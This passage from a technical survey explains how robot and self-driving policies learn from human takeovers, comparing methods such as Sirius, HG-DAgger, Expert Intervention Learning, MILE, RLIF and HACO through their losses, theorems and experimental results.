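Intervention Weighted Regression has an obvious flaw: the steps the policy copies include the mistakes that led to the takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove them in Sirius. The system sorts the recorded steps into four classes and decides what share of the training each class should have:

- Corrections make up 50%.
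- The 15 steps before each takeover have a share of zero.
- Demonstrations keep the share they have in the recorded data.
- The learner's other steps fill whatever remains.

Each step's weight is the target share of its class divided by that class's actual share of the recordings. If corrections make up an eighth of the recordings but should make up half of the training, each correction step has a weight of four.

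We can apply all three rules to the running episode. It has 20 corrective steps, so we add 60 steps of starting demonstrations in the table. Both research teams ended their first round at this ratio. Liu and colleagues explain that Intervention Weighted Regression puts demonstrations in the same pool as the learner's steps.

| Steps | Number | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
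|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting demonstrations | 60 | 75% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Learner, 1–45 and 81–100 | 65 | 0% | 23.2% | 12.5% |
| Learner, 46–60 | 15 | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Corrections, 61–80 | 20 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Under Intervention Weighted Regression, about a twentieth of the training goes into copying steps 46 to 60, most of which are the drift. Sirius avoids this if its window is long enough. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their robot performed about 15 actions in the roughly two seconds their operator took to react. For the car's supervisor, the same rule gives only five steps, so the policy would still be trained to copy the bad steering from steps 50 to 55.

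Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks, including inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. They report that it beat the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. The share of steps under human control also fell further than with Intervention Weighted Regression. The real-robot results come from one training run per method and 32 trials. A single operator supervised each task, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits.

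The researchers also removed parts of the weighting in the simulated tasks. Success fell when they treated the steps before a takeover as ordinary learner steps, and when they gave no extra weight to the corrections. When they varied the share of corrections, success was highest at a 50% share and declined on either side. At the highest share, the training data contained none of the learner's steps, only demonstrations and corrections, as in HG-DAgger. The lower success there is further evidence that the learner's own good driving is worth keeping.

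Not all of the collected data is equally useful. Liu and colleagues limited storage to 500 episodes and deleted those with the fewest corrections first. The resulting policy did as well as or better than one trained on the full collection, which held more than 3,000 episodes for one task. It also trained about twice as fast. Deleting the episodes with the most corrections did not work as well.

### What copying can't teach

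Behaviour cloning trains a policy to match the supervisor, regardless of the outcome. The policy may be steadier than the supervisor, because training averages out some of their slips, but it cannot find a better manoeuvre than the ones it was given. This matters because corrections tend to be clumsy, as the previous section described. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the effect with simulated supervisors of varying skill. When the supervisor always succeeded at the task, HG-DAgger was competitive with methods that use reinforcement learning. With weaker supervisors, some of which succeeded only about half the time, it did worse than the researchers' own method for learning from imperfect corrections.

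HG-DAgger also performed worse than that method in the researchers' comparison using four human supervisors, but two of the reinforcement learning methods failed to learn within the allotted 8,000 to 12,000 steps. Copying produces results quickly, but the policy can't get very good if its supervisors are clumsy.

Copying corrections also makes recoveries a larger share of training than they are of good driving. In the running episode, a correction is mostly steering left from the right-hand edge. Suppose the learner's camera can't distinguish a position slightly right of centre from one near the edge. For the same camera view, a demonstration has the wheel straight and a correction has it 8° to the left. A policy trained to minimise squared error will output the weighted average. Using the shares in the table, that is 4° for HG-DAgger, 6.4° for the Sirius weights and 7° for Intervention Weighted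 Regression. The extra weight on corrections helps the car recover near the edge, but it also makes the car swerve when it is only slightly off centre.

A better sensor or a more expressive network reduces the problem. The policy in Sirius, for instance, can represent several likely actions instead of their average, but Liu and colleagues still attribute the decline above a 50% share to a loss of variety in the training data. A related problem is that old corrections stay in the dataset after the learner stops making the mistakes they repair, so some of the training goes into recoveries the policy no longer needs.

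A more basic limitation is that the supervisor's actions begin at step 61, so they show how to return from the edge but not how to steer at step 50, where a small change would have made the return unnecessary. As the next section proves, a policy can copy every recovery perfectly and still keep needing them. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) addresses part of this gap. It compares HG-DAgger with a method that receives the same human actions but also stores the actions the policy had proposed in their place, and trains the policy to prefer the human actions.

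### Copying in large robot models

Papers on newer methods often use these three as baselines and usually report better results, but the comparisons need care. *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people supervise several robots at once, reduced the rate of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA rewinds the robot after a failure, which takes more human input at first, so it started from a higher rate and had more room to reduce it.

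Copying remains a common way of adapting large pretrained models to a particular task. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes two such models that never folded a garment after training on successful demonstrations. Further training with HG-DAgger substantially improved both. In *Recova* (2026), training on human takeovers raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one of its tasks, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round. In the fourth round they took over in none of seven, and the policy completed six and failed one.

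Training can work with few corrections. *FlowDAgger* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and adapts its behaviour with 5 to 20 episodes containing takeovers. On a toolbox-packing task, ten of these episodes raised success from 13% to 80%, while retraining the whole model reached 63%. FlowDAgger beat full retraining on six of eight tasks, tied on one and lost on one, with 30 trials each.

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a three-billion-parameter model while it controls two robot arms, in sessions of less than an hour. Like Intervention Weighted Regression, their system samples human and learner actions in equal shares. In a session spent inserting screwdriver bits, people controlled only 1,432 of 38,839 steps (3.7%), so equal sampling gave each human action much more weight than each learner action.

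The system also labels each stretch of actions "human" or "policy", depending on which produced it. The model receives this label as an input during training, and in use the label is always set to "human". The model can therefore learn from its own past behaviour without having to reproduce it. In the running episode, the drift would enter the training labelled "policy", and the software would discard any stretch that straddled the handover at step 61.

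After training, the robot worked without help and made more progress on all four tasks than a model trained on a matching amount of additional demonstrations. For the bit-insertion task, Gu and colleagues also tested versions that lacked parts of the full system. Each version made 20 attempts at two stages, picking up the bit and inserting it. The full system completed 32 of the 40 stages. A version whose new training data included only human actions completed 27, and one that also included the learner's actions, but without labels, completed 26. These differences are small enough to be partly luck, and the researchers did not repeat the training. Still, the unlabelled version gained nothing from the learner's actions, whereas Mandlekar and colleagues found a benefit without labels. Gu and colleagues had discarded every failed episode, but they kept the learner's actions just before a takeover,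 which Sirius would have removed.

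## Training on when the supervisor stepped in, and when not

Unlike HG-DAgger, Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning trains on the steps that made a takeover necessary and on the long stretches when the supervisor did nothing. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) first presented the losses and theorem, and the team later expanded the work into a journal article.

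### Three constraints on one cost function

The learner has a function Q(s, a) that assigns a cost to every action in every state, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Q resembles a critic, but its task is easier because it only has to separate acceptable state-action pairs from unacceptable ones, using a fixed threshold B.

The record of a supervised drive supplies three kinds of constraint:

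- **Good enough.** If the supervisor left the learner alone, and no takeover followed within the blame window, then Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- **Bad.** For the learner's steps inside the blame window, Q(s, a) > B.
- **Correction.** For the supervisor's action a, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The first two constraints set the level of the cost, and the third ranks the actions. A step can therefore be both bad and a correction. For example, when a car is at the edge of the road, every action may have a cost above B, but steering left still has the lowest.

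Counting broken constraints would give a total that jumps as Q changes, which makes it hard to minimise. Spencer and colleagues use hinge losses instead. A hinge loss is zero while its constraint holds and then grows in proportion to the violation:

good-enough loss = max(0, Q(s, a) − B)

bad loss = max(0, B − Q(s, a))

correction loss = sum over all other actions a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

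total loss = (good-enough loss + bad loss) + λ × correction loss

The first two terms make up the bounds loss, which depends only on the timing of takeovers. The weight λ balances it against copying. The team set λ to 1 and B to 0. With a very large λ, the method becomes HG-DAgger.

Invented costs for the running episode illustrate how the losses work. At step 20, the learner's action has a cost of −0.5, which is below B, so there is no loss. At step 55, the learner steers right, which has a cost of −0.3. This step is in the blame window, so the loss is 0.3, and training raises the cost of steering right until another action has the lowest cost. At step 70, the supervisor steers left. If the costs are 0.2 for left, 0.1 for straight and 0.6 for right, the correction loss is 0.1, because only straight wrongly has a lower cost than left.

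The learner has to work out a replacement for the bad action at step 55 from good driving in similar states.

All three published losses are also zero if Q equals B for every state and action, which gives the policy no reason to prefer one action to another. A margin would fix this by requiring good pairs to lie clearly below B, bad pairs clearly above it, and the supervisor's action clearly below the alternatives. The team's learners did learn to drive, so they evidently didn't settle on this solution, but a low loss doesn't prove that a policy can tell good actions from bad ones.

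### What the theorem promises

When Q is linear in its parameters, the losses are convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But every new policy visits different states and produces different data. Spencer and colleagues handle this as DAgger does, by retraining on the data from all rounds so far. Each round's data defines a loss, and the next policy uses the parameters that minimize the total loss over all rounds.

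The guarantee again depends on regret. Here, regret is the average loss of these policies, each measured on its own round, minus the average loss of the best single set of parameters in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, meaning losses with enough curvature, this procedure's regret shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds.

By the theorem, at least one policy in the series has an expected loss of at most ε + γ on the states it reaches itself, where ε is the average loss of the best single set of parameters and γ is the regret. This is because the best policy in the series can't have a higher loss than the series average, which is ε + γ by the definition of regret.

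The guarantee is only useful if ε is small, which requires one cost function to fit the labels from every round. This in turn requires features that distinguish good pairs from bad ones and a supervisor who keeps to one permitted set. The proof assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the learner leaves this set, and it counts the takeover as the end of the learner's drive. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, although the same training procedure can use them. It limits the loss rather than the number of crashes, so a policy trained on wrong labels can have a low loss and still drive badly.

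The theorem applies to each part of the loss separately. With the bounds loss alone, the learner can find a policy that stays in the permitted set even if the supervisor only presses an emergency stop. With the correction loss alone, the theorem guarantees how well the policy imitates the supervisor after a takeover but doesn't limit how often takeovers happen.

### Copying every recovery and still needing rescue

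Spencer and colleagues show this gap with a small example, which we can picture as a road with two forks. Turning left at the first fork leads to a second fork, which is outside the permitted set. The supervisor always takes over there and turns left. Turning right at the first fork avoids the second.

A policy chooses a direction at each fork, so there are four possible policies. The team assigns a penalty of 1 for each bad state and 1 for each action that disagrees with a correction.

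| First fork | Second fork | Bounds loss | Correction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 2 | 0 |
| left | right | 2 | 1 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger uses only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them turns left at the first fork on every drive, and the supervisor has to take over every time. More takeovers won't improve it, because it already makes the same choice as the supervisor at the second fork. Adding the bounds loss breaks the tie in favour of turning right at the first fork.

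The example leaves out the starting demonstrations that HG-DAgger normally keeps in its training data. A single demonstration of the right turn at the first fork would also break the tie. So the problem arises in states that the demonstrations don't cover, or that the learner can't distinguish from others. In the running episode, step 50 corresponds to the first fork and step 61 to the second. If the demonstrations include many examples of a car slightly right of centre, copying them may well teach the correct steering at step 50.

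### Results on a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. The car chose among 64 preset manoeuvres. Its cost function was a weighted sum of measurements such as how sharply a manoeuvre curved and how close it came to an obstacle. Every method started with the same very bad weights and one example drive, then went through 24 rounds of up to 70 steps each.

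| Method | Supervisor steps until collision-free | All steps until collision-free | Final jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | not within 1,680 | not within 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Jerkiness measures how quickly the steering angle changes. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps and needed less correction along the way, but its final policy weaved. The team attributes this to HG-DAgger learning mostly from recoveries, which are jerky, while their own method also learned from smooth driving when the supervisor did not intervene.

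On this car, training on the absence of takeovers improved driving style but didn't reduce the human effort needed to avoid collisions. The cloned policy drove the most smoothly but kept crashing, so smoothness alone isn't enough. HG-DAgger was also at a disadvantage because it had only one example drive, whereas Kelly and colleagues gave it 10,000 steps of demonstrations. More ordinary driving in the data might have reduced the weaving.

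The simulation results were more favourable. In both a corridor and a right turn, Expert Intervention Learning reached a lower error than HG-DAgger, DAgger and behaviour cloning for the same number of supervisor steps and for the same total number of steps.

### When silence is not approval

The simulated supervisor in those tests was perfectly consistent, so the racing-game test described earlier, which had an inconsistent supervisor, is a better guide to what happens with a novice. The learner started from a heavily simplified 8-by-8 image of the track and trained only the 27 numbers in the output layer. Because it used the internal features of the supervisor's own network, it could in principle have reproduced the supervisor's scores exactly. Its plateau therefore seems to come from the contradictory labels rather than from the learner being too simple for the task.

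Reviewers of the 2020 conference paper by Spencer and colleagues had expected this kind of problem. One wrote that the permitted set would shift during training with real people. A supervisor may accept a manoeuvre early on but correct it a few rounds later, so it enters the data first as good enough and then as bad. The reviewer cited 2017 research on people whose judgements depend on the learner's current performance.

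This reviewer also objected to the claim of novelty, because researchers in interactive machine learning had already drawn conclusions from a trainer's silence. A 2016 study by Loftin and colleagues, for example, modelled individual trainers' feedback habits to interpret their silence. Spencer and colleagues made a narrower contribution by combining silence with takeovers and corrections in one loss with a guarantee. Unlike theirs, the older work allowed silence to mean different things for different people.

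Another reviewer asked what would happen if the supervisor passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The correction constraints then conflict, because left has to score both better and worse than right. This may be less harmful than it sounds, because both corrections make going straight score worse than the side the supervisor chose. Left and right can end up with equal scores, and the policy will pick one. By contrast, a policy that averages the supervisor's steering angles could drive into the obstacle.

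### Modelling the decision to take over

A fixed blame window treats all silence outside it alike. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE* (2025), instead estimate how likely the supervisor was to take over at each step. They assume that a supervisor compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if the difference is worth the effort:

probability of a takeover = average of Φ(average of [ln π(a) − ln π(a′)] − c)

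π is the supervisor's policy. The outer average is over the actions a the supervisor might take, and the inner average is over the actions a′ they expect from the robot. c is the effort of taking over. Φ converts a score into a probability. Scores of −1, 0 and 1 give 16%, 50% and 84%.

The log probability of each action stands in for its value. This assumes that a supervisor chooses good actions more often than bad ones, and that the difference between two actions' log probabilities equals the difference in their values. The method therefore needs no reward or critic.

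Suppose the supervisor, near the edge of the road, would steer left with probability 0.9 and straight with probability 0.1, and that c = 1. If they expect the robot to go straight, the score for left is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 − 1 = 1.2, which gives an 88% chance of a takeover to steer left. The score for straight is −1, which gives a 16% chance of a takeover to go straight. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives an overall takeover probability of 81%. If the supervisor expects the robot to steer left, the same calculation gives 14%.

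During training, the learner's policy takes the place of π, and a second network estimates what the supervisor expects from the robot. For continuous actions, the loss has two equally weighted parts:

loss = ½ × (error in predicting, at every step, whether a takeover occurred) + ½ × (negative log probability of the corrections)

The first part of the loss is a cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, and it adjusts both networks. A step without a takeover pushes the policy to give more probability to the actions the supervisor expected, because otherwise the model would have predicted a takeover. The second part is ordinary copying and adjusts only the policy.

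On a real robot arm, Korkmaz and Bıyık used MILE to train a policy to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, with three episodes of takeovers per round. The policy reached 80% success after four rounds, or 12 episodes, while HG-DAgger and the two weighted copying methods from the previous section barely improved. In simulation, MILE had the best or joint-best result on all four tasks, but the setup strongly favored it because the simulated supervisors took over according to MILE's own model.

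A study with ten people is a fairer test of the model. They took over on 30% to 40% of steps. MILE predicted their takeovers better than either a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or always predicting no takeover.

The model uses only the current state, which Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge as a limitation, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people respond to progress lost over several steps. The model also doesn't account for reaction time, so it counts the supervisor's delay at steps 56 to 60 of the running episode as five decisions not to take over. It can partly attribute these to the supervisor expecting the car to correct itself. Otherwise, it will infer that the drift was acceptable.

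### Extending a takeover to predicted states

Early takeovers leave the dangerous states out of the data. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predicted states. Once a second, their software predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if the learner repeats its proposed action, and shows the path on the screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to trouble.

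At every step of the takeover, the software then does the following:

1. It records the supervisor's action, and the action that the learner would have taken.
2. It predicts the next L states that the car would reach if it repeated the learner's action.
3. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a preference pair: the supervisor's action is better here than the learner's.

The policy trains on these pairs and on the corrections:

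loss = −ln σ(β × [ln π(supervisor's action) − ln π(learner's action)]) − ln π(correction)

The first term is an average over the preference pairs and the second over the corrections. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and π is now the learner's policy. The first term falls when the policy makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to the learner's, but this effect is weak at the team's setting of β = 0.1. If the policy gives the supervisor's action a probability of 0.2 and the learner's action 0.6, the term is 0.75. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it only to 0.64.

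The supervisor chose their action for the current state, not for the predicted ones, so the labels become less reliable further ahead. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this:

performance gap = O(√(training error + label error) + coverage error)

The O means "at most in proportion to". The coverage error is the difference between the states in the preference data and the states the learner visits. Predicting further ahead lowers the coverage error but raises the label error. Users can't choose L from the bound, because nobody knows the sizes of these errors in advance. In the driving simulator, success peaked at L = 4 (0.4 seconds) and declined with longer predictions.

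Five students with driving licences supervised the training in this simulator. Each learner had 10,000 steps.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |

The second method uses reinforcement learning and belongs to the next section. The human drivers themselves succeeded 95% of the time.

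Expert Intervention Learning's 1% may not be typical. With a simulated supervisor, the method reached 53% on a table-wiping task, slightly above Intervention Weighted Regression at 51%. A poor fit with this simulator could explain part of the low result, because Spencer and colleagues designed the method for a short list of manoeuvres and the simulator requires continuous steering and acceleration.

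Cai and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, using a simulated supervisor. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, plain copying of the corrections 42%, and training on preferences alone 4%. When the learner copied the supervisor's action in the predicted states, instead of only preferring it to its own, success was 36%, lower than with no predictions at all. A preference only requires the supervisor's action to be better than the learner's. A steering angle that is right at one point on the road may be wrong four steps later, but it is probably still better than continuing towards the edge.

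The method needs a usable prediction, but a simple formula for the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well as running the simulator forward (78%). All these tests were run in simulation, and the team assumes that the supervisor's corrections are optimal.

### Preference pairs from driving takeovers

Two driving projects also turn takeovers into preference pairs, but without predicted states. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, use a simulated expert that has perfect information about the traffic. It takes over for two seconds when it foresees a collision or when its steering differs too much from the policy's. The policy first copies the corrections. It then trains on pairs in which the expert's action is the better one and the policy's current favourite is the worse one:

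loss = −ln σ(β × [ln π(expert's action) − ln π(policy's favourite)] − γ) + ln σ(−γ)

Here γ is a small margin. The last term makes the loss zero once the expert's action is ranked highest, so training doesn't keep adjusting choices that are already right.

On a test with 220 simulated routes, four rounds of training raised the share of routes completed in time and without violations from 25% to 41%. Of the two training stages, copying alone reached 30% and preference training alone 33%, while both together reached 35%. The difference between the last two is about four routes, so the evidence for combining the stages is weak.

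The policy also kept needing help. The first round produced 8,596 takeover samples, and each of the next four produced about 6,000, with no steady decline. If every round covered a similar amount of driving, the policy improved but did not need many fewer takeovers after the second round.

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collected takeovers from people. When the model, which reasons about camera images in words, caused a collision or got stuck while driving in a simulator, a driver wearing a virtual-reality headset went through the scene again and took over. Each takeover became one pair, with the driver's behaviour preferred to the model's. Success rose from 20% to 50%, but this was measured on a small subset of the test that TakeAD used. The subset's name, Dev10, and the round percentages suggest ten routes, in which case the model went from two successes to five. Fang and colleagues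 did not train a version that simply copied the same takeovers, so we can't tell whether the preference pairs caused the gain.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, worked with 11,162 takeovers from cars on real roads in three Chinese cities. They decided against pairs, because nobody knows how a plan that the car never carried out would have ended. Their method has three stages:

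1. For each moment, the software assembles possible six-second paths. These include the model's own plans, variations on them, and the driver's correction shifted earlier in steps of half a second.
2. A scoring network learns to favour paths close to what the car did in normal driving and after takeovers. If a takeover came within the next six seconds, it learns to rate the recorded path below the alternatives.
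3. In those six seconds, the best-scoring path replaces the recorded one as the training target if its score is clearly higher. The driving model then learns to imitate the new targets.

This addresses the weakness of a "bad" label by giving the learner a better path to follow before the takeover. But if the supervisor's steering from step 61 began at step 51, when the car was hardly off centre, it could carry the car across the middle of the road. Some of the shifted paths that Ren and colleagues illustrate leave the drivable area, so the scoring network is necessary.

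In tests on scenes reconstructed from real drives, success rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for direct imitation of the recorded paths. Navigation accounted for 36% of the takeovers, lane changes for 34%, and avoiding obstacles for 22%. A driver who takes over because the car has missed a turn finds its behavior unacceptable, but that behavior isn't always unsafe. A learner trained on the timing of takeovers will confuse what drivers won't accept with what is unsafe.

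### Labels for the running episode

The methods label the same 100 steps differently. The table uses Spencer and colleagues' 15-step blame window and a prediction length of four steps.

| Steps | Expert Intervention Learning | MILE | Predictive Preference Learning | TakeAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | good enough | no takeover | unused | unused |
| 46–60 | bad | no takeover | unused | unused |
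| 61–80 | copy | takeover, copy | copy, plus 100 preference pairs | copy, plus 20 preference pairs |
| 81–100 | good enough | no takeover | unused | unused |

The 100 pairs come from 20 corrective steps with five states each, the current one and four predicted ones. They cover places the car would have reached had it kept drifting past the point of the takeover. CoReVLA would produce a single pair from the whole episode.

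Predictive Preference Learning and TakeAD give no label to step 50, where the bad steering began, and MILE labels it as if nothing was wrong. Expert Intervention Learning marks the step as bad. Ren and colleagues would go back furthest, since steps 1 to 60 all fall within six seconds of the takeover. They would mark down the recorded path from each of these steps, even those where the car was driving well, and rely on the scoring network to leave the scores of good targets unchanged.

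## Reinforcement learning with takeovers as the only reward

A critic counts later penalties against earlier actions, so a method that uses one does not need a blame window. Several such methods also give the learner no reward for the task itself.

The main reason for dropping the task reward is that good driving is hard to define, which is also the main reason for using imitation. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, consider it intractable to design a reward that would teach a car to overtake, yield, brake in emergencies and negotiate with other vehicles. A learner may also find a loophole in the reward and collect it without doing the task. A supervisor can judge driving to be bad by taking over, without having to define bad driving. The drawback is that the learner gets information only about what the supervisor would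 not accept, and none about success.

### Ending the drive at the takeover

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven before a takeover. Episodes also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h.

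The policy started from random weights and received one camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. With the raw image, training took 35 episodes, and the policy still needed one takeover on the test drive. When a second network first compressed the image, the car drove the whole road without help after 11 episodes, or about 15 minutes. Driving straight ahead at a constant speed would have required 11 takeovers. These were the best results for each version, all on the same road.

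Safety drivers sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road. They then used an "undo" command, which removed the episode from training and restored the earlier policy. Otherwise, the learner would have lost reward for something it didn't cause.

This reward depends on speed as well as takeovers. The method also does not use corrections. In the running episode, the drive would end after step 60. Kendall and colleagues warn that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rare.

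### A penalty on the step before the takeover

*RLIF*, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), removes speed from the reward as well. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, including those the supervisor drives. In the running episode, step 60 gets −1 and the other 99 steps get 0.

The method doesn't require good corrections, which is useful because people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver will learn to slam on the brakes instead of avoiding the situation in the first place.

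The critic carries the penalty back to earlier steps. During training, its estimate for each step moves towards a target:

target = reward for this step + γ × estimate for the next step

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose it is 0.95, the penalty is the only reward, and the car always follows the recorded path. Step 60 then has a value of −1, step 59 has 0 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.95, and step t has −0.95^(60 − t). The table compares this discount factor with those that Kendall and colleagues (0.90) and Luo and colleagues (0.99) used.

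| Step | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, last before the takeover | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 50, bad steering begins | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| 46 | −0.23 | −0.49 | −0.87 |
| 31, good driving | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.00 | −0.05 | −0.55 |

The discount factor partly replaces the blame window, because it determines how far back the penalty reaches, but it doesn't separate good steps from bad ones. With a factor of 0.99, the good driving at step 31 receives almost as large a penalty as the steering error at step 50.

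The difference has to come from other episodes. If most drives that pass through a state like the one at step 31 end without a takeover, their rewards of zero raise its value back towards 0. At step 50, if steering right leads to a takeover and steering straight does not, the two actions have values of −0.90 and 0, and the policy shifts towards steering straight. The critic can compare the two reliably only if the data include a car that steered straight from a similar position.

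RLIF needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen, because some of the data come from the supervisor. Luo and colleagues use an existing one, RLPD, without changes. RLPD trains several critics together and can update them many times for each new step, which helps it combine a few old recordings with new experience. The replay buffer, which stores past steps for the algorithm to sample during training, starts with a small set of demonstrations whose rewards are all zero.

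### The timing assumption and the bound

RLIF can only work if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model the supervisor as follows:

probability of a takeover = β if Q(supervisor's action) > Q(learner's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q is the supervisor's estimate of how good an action is in the current state, and δ is how much worse the learner's action must be before the supervisor objects. In the simulations, β was typically 0.95. Q belongs to a reference policy, which may be much better than the supervisor's own driving, since someone who drives poorly may still recognise poor driving.

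Suppose that training finds a policy that is optimal for the takeover reward. Let a policy's shortfall be the amount by which its expected return, measured by the true but hidden task reward, falls below the best possible. Luo and colleagues prove that:

learner's shortfall ≤ min(reference policy's shortfall, supervisor's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

ε is the larger of two shares of the learner's states, the share in which its action differs from the supervisor's and the share in which it differs from the reference policy's. The last term arises because a policy that avoids takeovers loses at most δ whenever its action differs from the preferred one, and summing these losses with discounting gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The corresponding bound for DAgger has the supervisor's shortfall in place of the minimum.

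For example, if δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 5. If the reference policy falls 5 points short and the supervisor falls 12 points short, RLIF's shortfall is at most 5 + 5 = 10 and DAgger's is at most 12 + 5 = 17. The smaller bound doesn't prove that RLIF does better in a particular case, although Luo and colleagues construct an example to show that both bounds are tight.

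The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own driving would not trigger a takeover, so the value of each of the supervisor's actions must be within δ of the reference policy's. In the example, this means the supervisor can be at most δ/(1 − γ) = 10 points worse than the reference policy. The theorem therefore doesn't cover supervisors with excellent judgement but very poor control, the group for which RLIF showed its largest gains in the experiments.

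### RLIF's results

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on three simulated tasks: rotating a pen in a robot hand, moving a two-legged walker forward, and moving a one-legged hopper forward. They varied the skill of the simulated supervisor. A score of about 100 matches a good expert's performance.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Cloning the starting data |
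|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF far outperformed the weak supervisors who trained it. Their corrections made HG-DAgger score lower than a policy cloned from the starting data alone. Comparing the two RLIF columns shows that the timing of takeovers provided much of the information, particularly when the corrections were poor. HG-DAgger narrowly won on the walker, scoring 113, when the strong supervisor took over at random and controlled about 85% of the steps.

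Even with a weak supervisor, RLIF started from expert data, and a good reference policy determined when takeovers happened. A weak human supervisor might lack both advantages. RLIF tolerates poor control by the supervisor much better than poor judgement about when to take over. On the walker, with the supervisor who scored 20, its score fell from 103 with the good reference policy to 67 with a mediocre one and 34 with a bad one.

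Luo and colleagues also tested it on a real robot arm with a human operator. Training started from five imperfect demonstrations, and the operator took over by touching a 3D mouse. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds on a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded in 95% of trials. Writing a reward for that task would be difficult, because software would have to recognise the state of the cloth.

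### Learning from the overridden action

RLIF ignores the actions that the supervisor overrode, which Predictive Preference Learning uses for its preference pairs. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the method of Li and colleagues, uses them to train a critic. Its policy maximises:

proxy value + entropy − expected takeover cost

The proxy value comes from a critic trained without a task reward. On takeover steps, training raises the critic's value for the supervisor's action relative to its value for the learner's. On all steps, training also applies RLIF's backward update with the reward removed, which spreads these preferences to steps without a takeover.

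Entropy measures how random the policy's actions are. HACO favours randomness, which makes the learner try more of the actions the supervisor allows and so reach highly valued states more often.

A second critic predicts the takeover cost. Only the first step of a takeover has a cost:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity of the learner's and supervisor's actions

The cosine similarity is 1 if two actions point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that at step 61 the learner proposes (0.5 right, 0.5 throttle) and the supervisor chooses (0.5 left, 0.5 throttle). These actions are at right angles, so the cost is 1. If the learner had just begun to recover and proposed the same action as the supervisor, the cost would be 0.

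This reduces the penalty when a supervisor reacts late and interrupts an action that was already correct. But cosine similarity ignores the size of an action. If the wheel is straight, light braking and an emergency stop point in the same direction, so the penalty is 0 even if only the emergency stop would have avoided a crash.

The takeover penalty was essential. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the trained car never left its starting point. With no penalty, it drove straight for the edge of the road, where the supervisor had always rescued it. Both versions had a success rate of zero, though Li and colleagues could do only limited human testing of such variants.

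The main tests of HACO used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. A person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised the learner for 30,000 steps and controlled about 8,300 of them. After roughly 50 minutes of training, the policy succeeded on 83% of drives in new scenes. The best conventional reinforcement learner, which had a hand-written reward, reached 82% after a million steps. It crashed about 2,800 times during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

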